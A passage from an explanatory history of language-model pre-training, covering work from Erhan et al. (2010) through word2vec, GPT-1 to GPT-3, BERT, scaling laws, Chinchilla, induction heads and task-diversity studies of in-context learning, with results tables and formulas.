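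*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) tested two explanations. The first was that pre-training makes optimisation easier, by starting the weights at a point from which later training can reach a lower error on the training examples. The second was that it improves generalisation by acting as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting the accidents of its training data. The network would then do better on new examples but no better on the training examples.

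They first tested whether pre-training helps only because it makes the weights larger, since larger weights might be a better place to start. They recorded how the weights in each layer were distributed after pre-training, then drew new starting weights at random from that distribution, which preserved the sizes but destroyed the pattern. With two hidden layers, networks that started this way misread 1.69% of the digits, compared with 1.77% from an ordinary random start and 1.37% after real pre-training, so most of the benefit came from the pattern.

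The MNIST experiments mostly supported generalisation as the explanation. Erhan and colleagues trained networks from 400 different random starts and found that, at equal training loss, the pre-trained networks had lower test loss. Without pre-training, test error rose once a network had more than two hidden layers, and networks with five could not learn the task at all, whereas the error of pre-trained networks kept falling up to four layers.

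However, pre-training made very small networks worse. Erhan and colleagues suggest that it fills a layer with features that capture the main ways images vary, and only some of those help to tell a 4 from a 9. A small layer, unlike a large one, may not have room for the useful ones. More generally, they say that learning what the inputs look like, P(X), helps only to the extent that it helps with learning which label goes with which input, P(Y|X). Sutskever's argument about compressing file X together with file Y depends on the same condition.

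Erhan and colleagues also tested pre-training with nearly unlimited data, distorting the MNIST digits to produce 10 million training examples. An ordinary regulariser helps less as data accumulate, because there are fewer chance patterns left to fit. The benefit of pre-training didn't fade, and a pre-trained network now had a lower error on the training examples too, which looks like easier optimisation after all. To reconcile the results, they proposed that the earliest examples push the weights into a region that later training never leaves, so pre-training would have a lasting effect because it comes first.

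The layer-by-layer method soon fell out of use as researchers found simpler ways to train deep networks. These included dropout, which switches off random units during training, and units with simpler activation functions. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville report that with such techniques, networks trained on labels alone beat pre-trained ones even on datasets of MNIST's size, with about 5,000 labelled examples per class. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used no unsupervised pre-training in the image classifier that won over the field in 2012. A 2015 study of chemical activity, which the textbook cites, found that pre-training helped considerably on many prediction tasks but was slightly harmful on average.

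In most of this work, features were reused on the same kind of data they were learned from. A network pre-trained on digits, for example, went on to classify digits. An early sign that features could transfer to new categories came in 2011, when unsupervised pre-training won two competitions. Entrants learned features from one set of categories and then classified examples of new ones, with between a handful and a few dozen labels per category. In one of the competitions, deeper features reduced the number of labels needed for the new categories.

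By 2016, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville could describe unsupervised pre-training as "largely abandoned", with one exception. The exception was language.

### Vectors for words

In a digital image, similar shades of grey have similar values, so the numbers a network receives already carry some meaning. Words have to be given numbers, and the simplest method is to represent each word as a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in its own place and zeros everywhere else. This makes "coffee" exactly as far from "tea" as from "parliament", so what a network learns about coffee doesn't help it with tea. Labelled datasets were far too small to teach a network how a hundred thousand words relate to one another, but unlabelled text was plentiful.

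Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, gave each word a short list of adjustable numbers, now called a word vector or embedding. One network shared these vectors across several labelled tasks, such as marking parts of speech and finding names. It also trained on an unlabelled task made from Wikipedia. The program took a short window of text, replaced the middle word with a random one, and trained the network to give the genuine window a higher score. The cost for each pair was

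$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-f(s)+f(s^{w})\bigr)$$

where f is the network's score, s is the genuine window and s with a superscript w is the same window with w in the middle. The cost drops to zero once the genuine text scores at least one point higher. Words that fit the same gaps, as "coffee" and "tea" do, end up with similar vectors. *Word Embeddings* (2019), a survey, credits Collobert and Weston with the first model designed specifically to learn such vectors, which earlier language models had produced as a by-product.

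In 2008 the labelled and unlabelled tasks were trained together. Collobert, Weston and their co-authors separated the two stages in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011). They first learned word vectors from about 631 million words of Wikipedia, and a second version added 221 million words from Reuters. They then used the vectors as starting values for each task's network. Researchers could now publish the pre-trained vectors for others to download.

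Word vectors became ubiquitous mostly because they became faster to learn. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which removed the hidden layer that took up most of the computation in earlier networks. This made the model cruder but allowed it to train on far more data. One version predicts a missing word by averaging the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it, while the other predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. Learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words now took less than a day. A follow-up co-authored by Sutskever, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reported that a single machine could process over 100 billion words in a day.

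Mikolov had noticed in earlier work that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "Queen". He and his colleagues turned this into a test of 19,544 questions, including ones on capital cities, currencies and past tenses. Nobody had labelled any words as capitals or currencies, so correct answers had to come from how people use the words.

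The results from Mikolov and colleagues were also early evidence that more data helps much more when a model has room to store what the data contains. Vectors of 50 numbers learned from 24 million words scored 13.4% on a restricted version of the test. Using about 33 times as much text raised the score to 23.2%, and making the vectors twelve times as long instead raised it to 24.0%. Doing both raised it to 50.4%. Mikolov and colleagues complained that other researchers were using plenty of text with vectors that were too short.

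Still, word vectors transfer only limited information about language. "Bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. The rest of the network, which had to work out what phrases like "not at all as bad as people say" mean, still started from random weights and learned only from the labelled examples.

### Whole networks that read text

The obvious next step was to pre-train that part as well. Dai and Le (2015) did so in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, using LSTMs, which keep a running summary of a text as they process it. They tried two kinds of training on unlabelled text. In one, the network predicted the next word. In the other, called a sequence autoencoder, it encoded a whole document into its summary and then had to reproduce the document from it. Dai and Le then used the weights from either method as the starting point for a classifier.

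They tested the method on classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The IMDB reviews are paragraphs long, while the Rotten Tomatoes examples are mostly single sentences.

| How the LSTM started | Error on IMDB | Error on Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| word2vec vectors, other weights random | 10.0% | 20.5% |
| Next-word prediction | 7.6% | 21.7% |
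| Sequence autoencoder | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| Sequence autoencoder with extra Amazon reviews | not tested | 16.7% |

On IMDB, pre-training the whole network nearly halved the error and slightly beat the best earlier result, an error of 7.42%. The paper gives two error rates for pre-training by next-word prediction, 7.64% in the table and 8.98% in the text. Pre-training also made training much more stable. Without it, adding units or letting the network learn from longer stretches of text could make training collapse.

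The Rotten Tomatoes results show more clearly where the gain came from. Pre-training on the dataset's own few thousand sentences didn't help, but pre-training on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews did. When Dai and Le used the same Amazon reviews only to make word vectors, the error was 23.3%, worse than with no pre-training. So the useful knowledge was in the weights that process words in order, which word vectors leave out. An earlier team had paid for labels on 215,154 phrases from the same dataset and reduced the error to 14.6%. Pre-training on unlabelled reviews achieved well over half of that reduction at a small fraction of the price.

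Dai and Le thought next-word prediction was the weaker of their two methods, because they suspected that a network trained this way would keep only what it needed for the next few words. Their own results were mixed, with next-word prediction slightly ahead at sorting newsgroup posts by topic (15.3% error against 15.6%). Still, anyone choosing an objective in 2015 based on this paper would probably have chosen the autoencoder. Language models remained in use for other purposes. In *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), Ramachandran, Liu and Le used two separately trained language models to initialize the reading and writing halves of systems that turn one text into another, such as translation systems.

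### The sentiment neuron

The experiment that did most to change minds at OpenAI about next-step prediction used a single-layer LSTM that read text one byte at a time, which was in some ways a step backwards. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Networks pre-trained on general text had given disappointing features for whole sentences, and supervised networks still beat them even when labels were scarce. Radford and his colleagues suspected that the pre-trained networks did poorly because they were too small and because researchers had trained them on novels but tested them on other kinds of text, such as reviews of consumer goods.

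"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017) matched its training data to its task, sentiment analysis, by using 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. It trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte, without star ratings or any other labels. One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors, and the network reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte.

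To test it, they froze the network and had it read sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a much-studied set of sentences from film reviews. They recorded the values of the network's 4,096 units at the end of each sentence and trained a linear classifier to judge its sentiment from those values. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 networks.

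The saving in labels was more striking than the record. OpenAI reported in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that 11 labelled sentences were enough to match one well-known supervised network and 232 to match the 30-network ensemble, both of which had been trained on 6,920.

So few examples sufficed because a single unit held most of the information about sentiment. The classifier's training procedure penalised it for using many units, and among those it kept, the researchers found one whose value was high after favourable text and low after unfavourable text. On IMDB reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers held the unit at its positive value, the network generated praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at the negative value it generated mostly complaints.

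Radford and colleagues call it an open question why a network trained to predict bytes developed this unit, but their best guess is that sentiment is useful for prediction. If a reviewer is angry in the first sentence, words like "waste" and "refund" become more probable in the third. If that guess is right, the unit is a small-scale example of the second premise of the argument for pre-training, since the network learned to represent a hidden cause of the text because keeping track of it lowered the loss. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "We were very surprised that our model learned an interpretable feature," and guessed that the same would happen in other large networks trained to predict the next step of their input.

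The surprising result also depended heavily on the experiment's data. Sentiment is close to the whole point of a review, so it would be hard to find a corpus in which tracking it is more useful. The network's advantage shrank or disappeared outside product reviews. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, where atmosphere and service matter, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Ten thousand times as many labels raised it by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%, and a linear classifier that counted short word sequences did slightly better (95.64%). The network did clearly worse than earlier methods on a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, which used sentences from picture and video captions, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

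Radford and colleagues thought it "unrealistic" to expect a network trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to capture the exact sentiment of a review, and they recommended a wider mix of training text. Within about a year, two of them were pre-training a model on books of this kind.

### GPT-1

Two other projects made language models the fashionable starting point in early 2018. ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, pre-trained an LSTM on Wikipedia, continued training it on text from the target task, and then fine-tuned it as a classifier. It unfroze the layers gradually so that training on the new labels would not erase what the model had learned. ELMo, by Matthew Peters and colleagues, addressed the "bank" problem by giving each word a vector that depended on the sentence around it. It ran one language model forwards over the sentence and another backwards, then combined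 their internal states to form the vectors. Researchers still had to design and train a network for each task, with these vectors as extra input.

OpenAI's first GPT, now usually called GPT-1, simplified both. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They wanted books because long unbroken passages let a model learn to use information from hundreds of words earlier. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences had been shuffled.

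In the first stage the model learns to predict the next token from up to 512 earlier ones. Training maximises L₁, which is the familiar loss with its sign reversed, summed over the tokens. In the second stage the model reads labelled examples from one task, and training maximises the probability of the right label y given the tokens x:

$$L_2(C)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_m)$$

where C is the labelled dataset. Radford and colleagues combined this with next-token prediction on the task's own texts, giving it half the weight:

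$$L_3(C)=L_2(C)+\lambda L_1(C),\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

The only new parts for each task were a few marker tokens and a final layer that turned the model's output into a label. Otherwise, the task only had to be written as a single run of text. To decide whether one sentence followed from another, the model read the first sentence, a separator and then the second. For a multiple-choice question, it read the passage, the question and one possible answer, repeated this for each answer, and compared the answers' scores. Three passes through the labelled data were usually enough.

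GPT-1 set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks, mostly beating networks that researchers had designed for a single task. On Story Cloze, where the model picks the right ending for a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from Chinese school exams, it rose from 53.3% to 59.0%. Both tasks involve keeping track of several sentences, where word vectors are least useful.

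GPT-1 did not lead on every task. On the smallest inference dataset, with 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0%, while a rival trained on several labelled tasks at once scored 61.7%. On the Stanford sentiment sentences it scored 91.3%, about the same as the review-trained network of 2017, but a later version of that network held the record at 93.2%. The 2017 warning about books was therefore too pessimistic, at least when fine-tuning can adjust the weights, but for a single known task it was still better to pre-train on text that resembled the task.

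Did pre-training cause the gains, or did the transformer? Radford and colleagues trained the same network on each labelled task from random weights. Its average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The average mixes accuracies with other kinds of score, so the individual results are more telling:

| Task | With pre-training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are (correlation × 100) | 82.0 | 30.9 |
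| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (correlation × 100) | 45.4 | 18.9 |
| Matching a question to a sentence that answers it (accuracy, %) | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| Inference across several genres (accuracy, %) | 81.8 | 75.7 |
| Inference, smallest dataset (accuracy, %) | 56.0 | 53.8 |

Showing transfer requires this comparison, and all eight tasks got worse without pre-training. Pre-training an LSTM instead of the transformer lowered the average by 5.6 points, much less than removing pre-training did. Dropping next-token prediction from the second stage raised the average slightly, to 75.0, so the benefit came from the first stage.

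Radford and colleagues also tested which layers held the transferred knowledge. They copied over only the word vectors, then added the first layer, then the second, and so on, leaving the remaining layers random. Accuracy on RACE and on the multi-genre inference task improved with every additional layer. This showed that all the layers of a language model were reusable, whereas in 2013 only the bottom layer had been.

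### Hiding words instead of predicting the next one

GPT-1 processes text strictly from left to right. In "She sat on the bank and watched the boats", it has to process "bank" without using "boats". This restriction is unavoidable when a model is trained to predict the next token, because otherwise its input would include the token it has to predict. But it is a handicap when classifying a sentence, because the whole sentence is available.

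BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018, removed the handicap by changing the objective. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. This resembles word2vec's prediction of a missing middle word, but BERT uses a deep transformer that reads the whole passage and takes word order into account. On the GLUE suite of language tests, BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8. The larger BERT had about three times as many weights as GPT-1 and had also trained on Wikipedia, but a version of GPT-1's size also outscored GPT-1.

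The masked objective has two drawbacks. The model learns from only about one token in seven on each pass, so it learns less from a given amount of text. The resulting model can also fill gaps but has no natural way to continue a prompt, an ability that none of the leading benchmarks of 2018 measured. Nearly everyone judged these models as sources of features for fine-tuning, and by that standard BERT's objective was the better one.

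### One copy for each task

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a user of GPT-1 or BERT who wanted twelve tasks done ended up with twelve networks. Each needed its own labelled dataset, which for GPT-1's tasks ranged from a few thousand examples to about 550,000. A network fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another could not answer exam questions, much as a network trained on one Atari game could not play another. But specialist networks had become easier to build. A team with a few thousand labels and no task-specific design could now beat systems built for that task alone. All of these tasks involved reading and classifying text, and none required the model to act in an environment.

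In a small experiment in the GPT-1 paper, Radford and colleagues tested the model without labels or fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot use. They used a simple rule for each of four tasks. To judge a film review, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For an exam question, they chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. To work out what a pronoun referred to, they replaced it with each candidate and compared how probable the rest of the sentence became.

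They repeated these tests at intervals during pre-training and plotted the results on a scale from random guessing to the best single supervised model of the time. The curves rose steadily as pre-training went on, although the model was not trained specifically for any of the tasks. Radford and colleagues took this as support for the idea that a language model learns to do such tasks because doing them improves its predictions. But a researcher had to devise each rule by hand, and the rules only let the model choose between prewritten answers.

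## Doing tasks without being trained on them

GPT-1's small zero-shot experiment suggested that fine-tuning might be unnecessary. If a model learns tasks while it learns to predict text, a user should be able to describe a task in writing and have the base model do it. OpenAI tested this idea properly in 2019 with GPT-2 and in 2020 with GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

### One set of weights for many tasks

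The usual definitions of zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no examples. A one-shot test adds one worked example. A few-shot test includes as many examples as fit into the model's context window, the longest stretch of text it can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, which was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. The model's weights stay fixed in all three.

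In-context learning is the improvement in a model's performance that comes from the text in its prompt. The improvement lasts only as long as the prompt, because the model's weights don't change. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, so the term refers to the improvement, whatever its mechanism.

Prompting addresses narrowness more directly than fine-tuning, which produces a separate specialist for each task. With prompting, the same weights can translate a letter and then answer a quiz question, and the user only has to type a different prompt. Nobody has to list the tasks in advance or collect thousands of labelled examples for each. Brown and colleagues add that a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset can learn accidental patterns in it, so its score may exaggerate how well it does the underlying task.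 Zero-shot scores are less prone to this problem, provided the test questions were not in the training text.

### GPT-2

Radford and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect GPT-2 to work without labels. When a document contains a question and its answer, supervised training scores a model only on the answer, while next-token prediction scores it on every token, including the answer's. A model that predicted the whole document as well as possible would therefore also answer as well as possible, but this holds only for a perfect predictor. In preliminary experiments with artificial documents of this kind, large enough models did learn several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

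Radford and colleagues wanted varied text so that it would contain many kinds of task. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was large enough, but much of it was unintelligible. They relied on Reddit's users to filter the web instead, keeping only pages whose links had earned at least three points of "karma". They then removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, which many tests draw on. The 45 million links yielded 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText. It contained many translations that people had written in passing, as in a remark that the word "perfume" sounds better in French as "parfum".

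OpenAI trained four models, from 117 million parameters (the size of GPT-1) to 1.5 billion, and called the largest GPT-2. The researchers first tested how well it predicted text from other datasets without further training. It set records on 7 of 8 language-modelling datasets. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42.2 and the record was 21.8 (lower is better). The sentences in that dataset are shuffled, so a model can't use anything from earlier in the document.

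On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. Most of its wrong answers were reasonable ways to continue the sentence but could not end it, because nothing in the input indicated that the next word had to be the last. A filter that blocked common words such as "the" raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%. Some errors in a zero-shot test therefore occur because the input doesn't specify everything the task requires.

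The most impressive result was on CoQA, a set of conversations in which one person asks another questions about a passage. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. This matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-2 never used. People score about 89, and a fine-tuned version of BERT came close to that. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often used a shortcut, answering a "who" question with some name from the passage.

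GPT-2 was much worse at other tasks. To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") at the end and let the model continue. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and 32.8 for the best system of the time. GPT-2's score fell by 6.4 points without the "TL;DR:", so the hint did change what the model was doing.

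For translation, the researchers used BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, where it could use its command of English, but the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had filtered out pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, some 500 times less than systems trained without paired translations normally used.

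GPT-2 got 4.1% right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions it had to answer from memory. Systems that could look up the answers got 30% to 50%. The smallest of the four models did no better than a program that gives one fixed answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", which scores 1.0%. But GPT-2 was more accurate when it was more confident, getting 63.1% right on the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

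Radford and colleagues describe the gains with size as log-linear, so each doubling of the parameters should add about the same number of points. This is only roughly true. On LAMBADA the four models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%, gains of about 6, 4 and 3 points per doubling. GPT-2 could also have learned more from its training data, since its loss on held-out pages was still falling when training stopped. It was natural to try a larger model, but training one would be expensive, and nobody knew how much it would help.

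### Predicting the loss before training

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a way to estimate this. (The first author is the Jared Kaplan who is now at Anthropic.) They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the word vectors, on an enlarged version of WebText. When data and training time were not the limit, the loss followed

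$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad N_c\approx 8.8\times10^{13}$$

where N is the number of parameters and the loss is in nats per token. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.076, or about 0.84. A model with 150 million parameters should have a loss of about 2.74 nats, one with 1.5 billion about 2.30, and one with 15 billion about 1.93. Each tenfold increase removes 16% of what is left. Halving the loss by size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

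This progress is slow but predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers, the number in GPT-2.

Two of their findings bear on generality. First, when they tested the models on books or Wikipedia instead of the kind of web pages the models were trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell with model size in the same way, so improvements on the training distribution carried over to other text. Second, larger models needed less data to reach a given loss. This is an improvement in learning efficiency, which Chollet wants to measure, but only for prediction.

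"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending a fixed computation budget on a very large model and stopping training long before its loss levels off. For a budget ten times larger, it recommended a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI and other developers followed this advice for the next two years.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of its training mix came from Common Crawl, filtered for pages that resembled high-quality text. The rest came from an enlarged WebText, books and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens to see how each ability changed with size.

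| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions about a passage (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA, quiz questions (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions (%) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE, Chinese high-school English exams (%) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

For the two sets of factual questions, the systems in the last column could search Wikipedia, while GPT-3 answered from memory. GPT-3 still beat them on TriviaQA. On CoQA, without being given any examples, it scored 26 points higher than GPT-2.

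GPT-3 did much less well on RACE. GPT-1, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, had scored 59.0% on the full set of questions after fine-tuning. GPT-3 scored 46.8% on the high-school questions and 58.1% on the easier middle-school ones, so it did worse overall. Prompting saved the work of collecting labels, but in 2020 it was often much less accurate than fine-tuning.

The benefit of examples varied a great deal. Translating from French into English, GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU with an instruction alone, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. One example is too little to teach a model French, so it must have mostly shown GPT-3 what kind of output was wanted. LAMBADA shows this more clearly. Brown and colleagues rewrote its passages as sentences with a blank at the end, so that the examples would show that exactly one word was missing. Accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4%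 with several. With one example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to reveal the pattern. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, so the ability to use examples depended on model size. Across 42 tests, average few-shot scores rose faster with size than average zero-shot scores did.

GPT-3 scored 49.4% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 32 examples in the prompt. Guessing would get 50%, and a fine-tuned BERT scored 69.6%. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings without success, and noticed that GPT-3 was weak on other tasks that require comparing two sentences. They suspected that reading only from left to right was part of the problem, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions, as BERT does. They were predicting that the design would need to change,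 but Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same left-to-right design and 540 billion parameters.

All these scores are now out of date. GPT-3 often got four-digit sums wrong, whereas in 2026 Kaplan described Anthropic's models as solving science problems and writing code, with the help of reinforcement learning after pre-training.

### The Chinchilla correction

GPT-3 turned out to be too large for the amount of text it had trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that treats size and data alike:

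$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since text is partly random. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by too little training. Enlarging the model reduces only the second term, so past some point the money is better spent on more text.

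They estimated where that point lies in three ways, and the results closely agreed that size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, a developer should multiply each by about 3.2, instead of multiplying size by 5.5 and data by 1.8. Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and had taken the losses for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, before the learning rate had come down. This made short training look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between size and data. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

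To test their estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which was later used to compress photographs and speech. It used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Professional-level forecasters had expected the record to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. One pair of models is weak evidence for a law, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

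People often quote the result as a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the finished model. Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

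### How prediction can produce in-context learning

The scaling laws predict the loss, but they don't explain why a network trained to predict text can pick up a pattern from its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified a mechanism, the induction head, that explains part of this ability. A head is one of a transformer's parallel attention operations. An induction head continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next.

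One of their examples is the opening of a Harry Potter novel, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times. Suppose that the model has just read "Mrs" again. The name "Dursley" begins with the token "D", and the model predicts that token in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a different head has copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "D" therefore carries a record that the previous token was "Mrs".
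2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions whose record matches the current token, "Mrs". It finds the first "D".
3. It copies that token towards the output, which raises the probability of "D" as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. It also makes mistakes. When the passage first mentions "Mrs Potter", a model with induction heads assigns a lower probability to "Potter" than a model without them, because it predicts another "Dursley".

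Text repeats itself constantly, so a network that can copy in this way predicts better, and training favours it. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the change was large enough to make a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning to add would hardly affect the curve.

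The timing alone could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause, such as the network learning to combine its layers. Because step 2 relies on step 1, a transformer with a single layer can't form induction heads, and single-layer models showed little in-context learning. To test for a causal link, the researchers modified the attention mechanism so that each position automatically carried information about the previous token. Single-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper ones acquired it sooner. The researchers also switched off induction heads in small trained models, and in the simplest ones, which consisted only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

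Translating after a few examples takes more than copying names. Olsson and colleagues propose that some heads match tokens that are similar instead of identical. Given a prompt with several English sentences and their French translations, such a head could match the end of the latest English sentence to the ends of earlier ones and make French words more probable. They found heads that both copied literally and responded to more abstract patterns, but their evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing induction heads from somewhat larger models and testing them on artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted at chance level. A model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to learn from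 the sequence. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

Theorists have begun to explain when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

### How many tasks does pre-training need?

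An induction head lets a model reuse a pattern from the prompt, but this doesn't show whether a model can learn a task absent from its training data, as a narrow agent in a new environment would need to. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a prompt could only select a task the model had already learned. But they used five tasks, and the web contains many more.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of pre-training tasks in a setting simple enough to calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example consists of an input, also eight numbers, and an output, which is the sum of the input's numbers weighted by w, plus random noise. The model receives up to 16 examples and predicts each output from the examples before it. During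 pre-training, all the examples come from a fixed set of M tasks.

There are two ideal strategies. One is to memorise the M tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\bigl(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\bigr)^2\Bigr)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the same kind of inference that Xie and colleagues described, and no strategy does better on the training tasks. It fails on a new task, because the true w is not on the list. The other strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates w directly from the examples:

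$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. It works equally well whether or not the task is familiar, and is the best possible method for new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The change was clearest when they were given more examples of each task. Extra examples pushed the larger transformers towards memorising if the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, extra examples made them better at new tasks, and they came close to the best possible performance.

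The models generalised even though memorising all the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours simpler solutions. Consistent with this, penalising large weights lowered the threshold. In small models, adding capacity raised it. The threshold grew slowly as the tasks became more complex, roughly doubling when the length of w doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

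These tasks are new only in a limited sense. They all have the same form and differ only in eight numbers, so the result doesn't show that a transformer could infer an unfamiliar kind of rule. Raventós and colleagues also note that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text. Still, training on more data from too few tasks makes a model more specialised. By analogy, an agent that plays the same seven games for longer probably wouldn't get better at an eighth. Web text may cover enough tasks to pass the threshold.

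### Do abilities appear suddenly?

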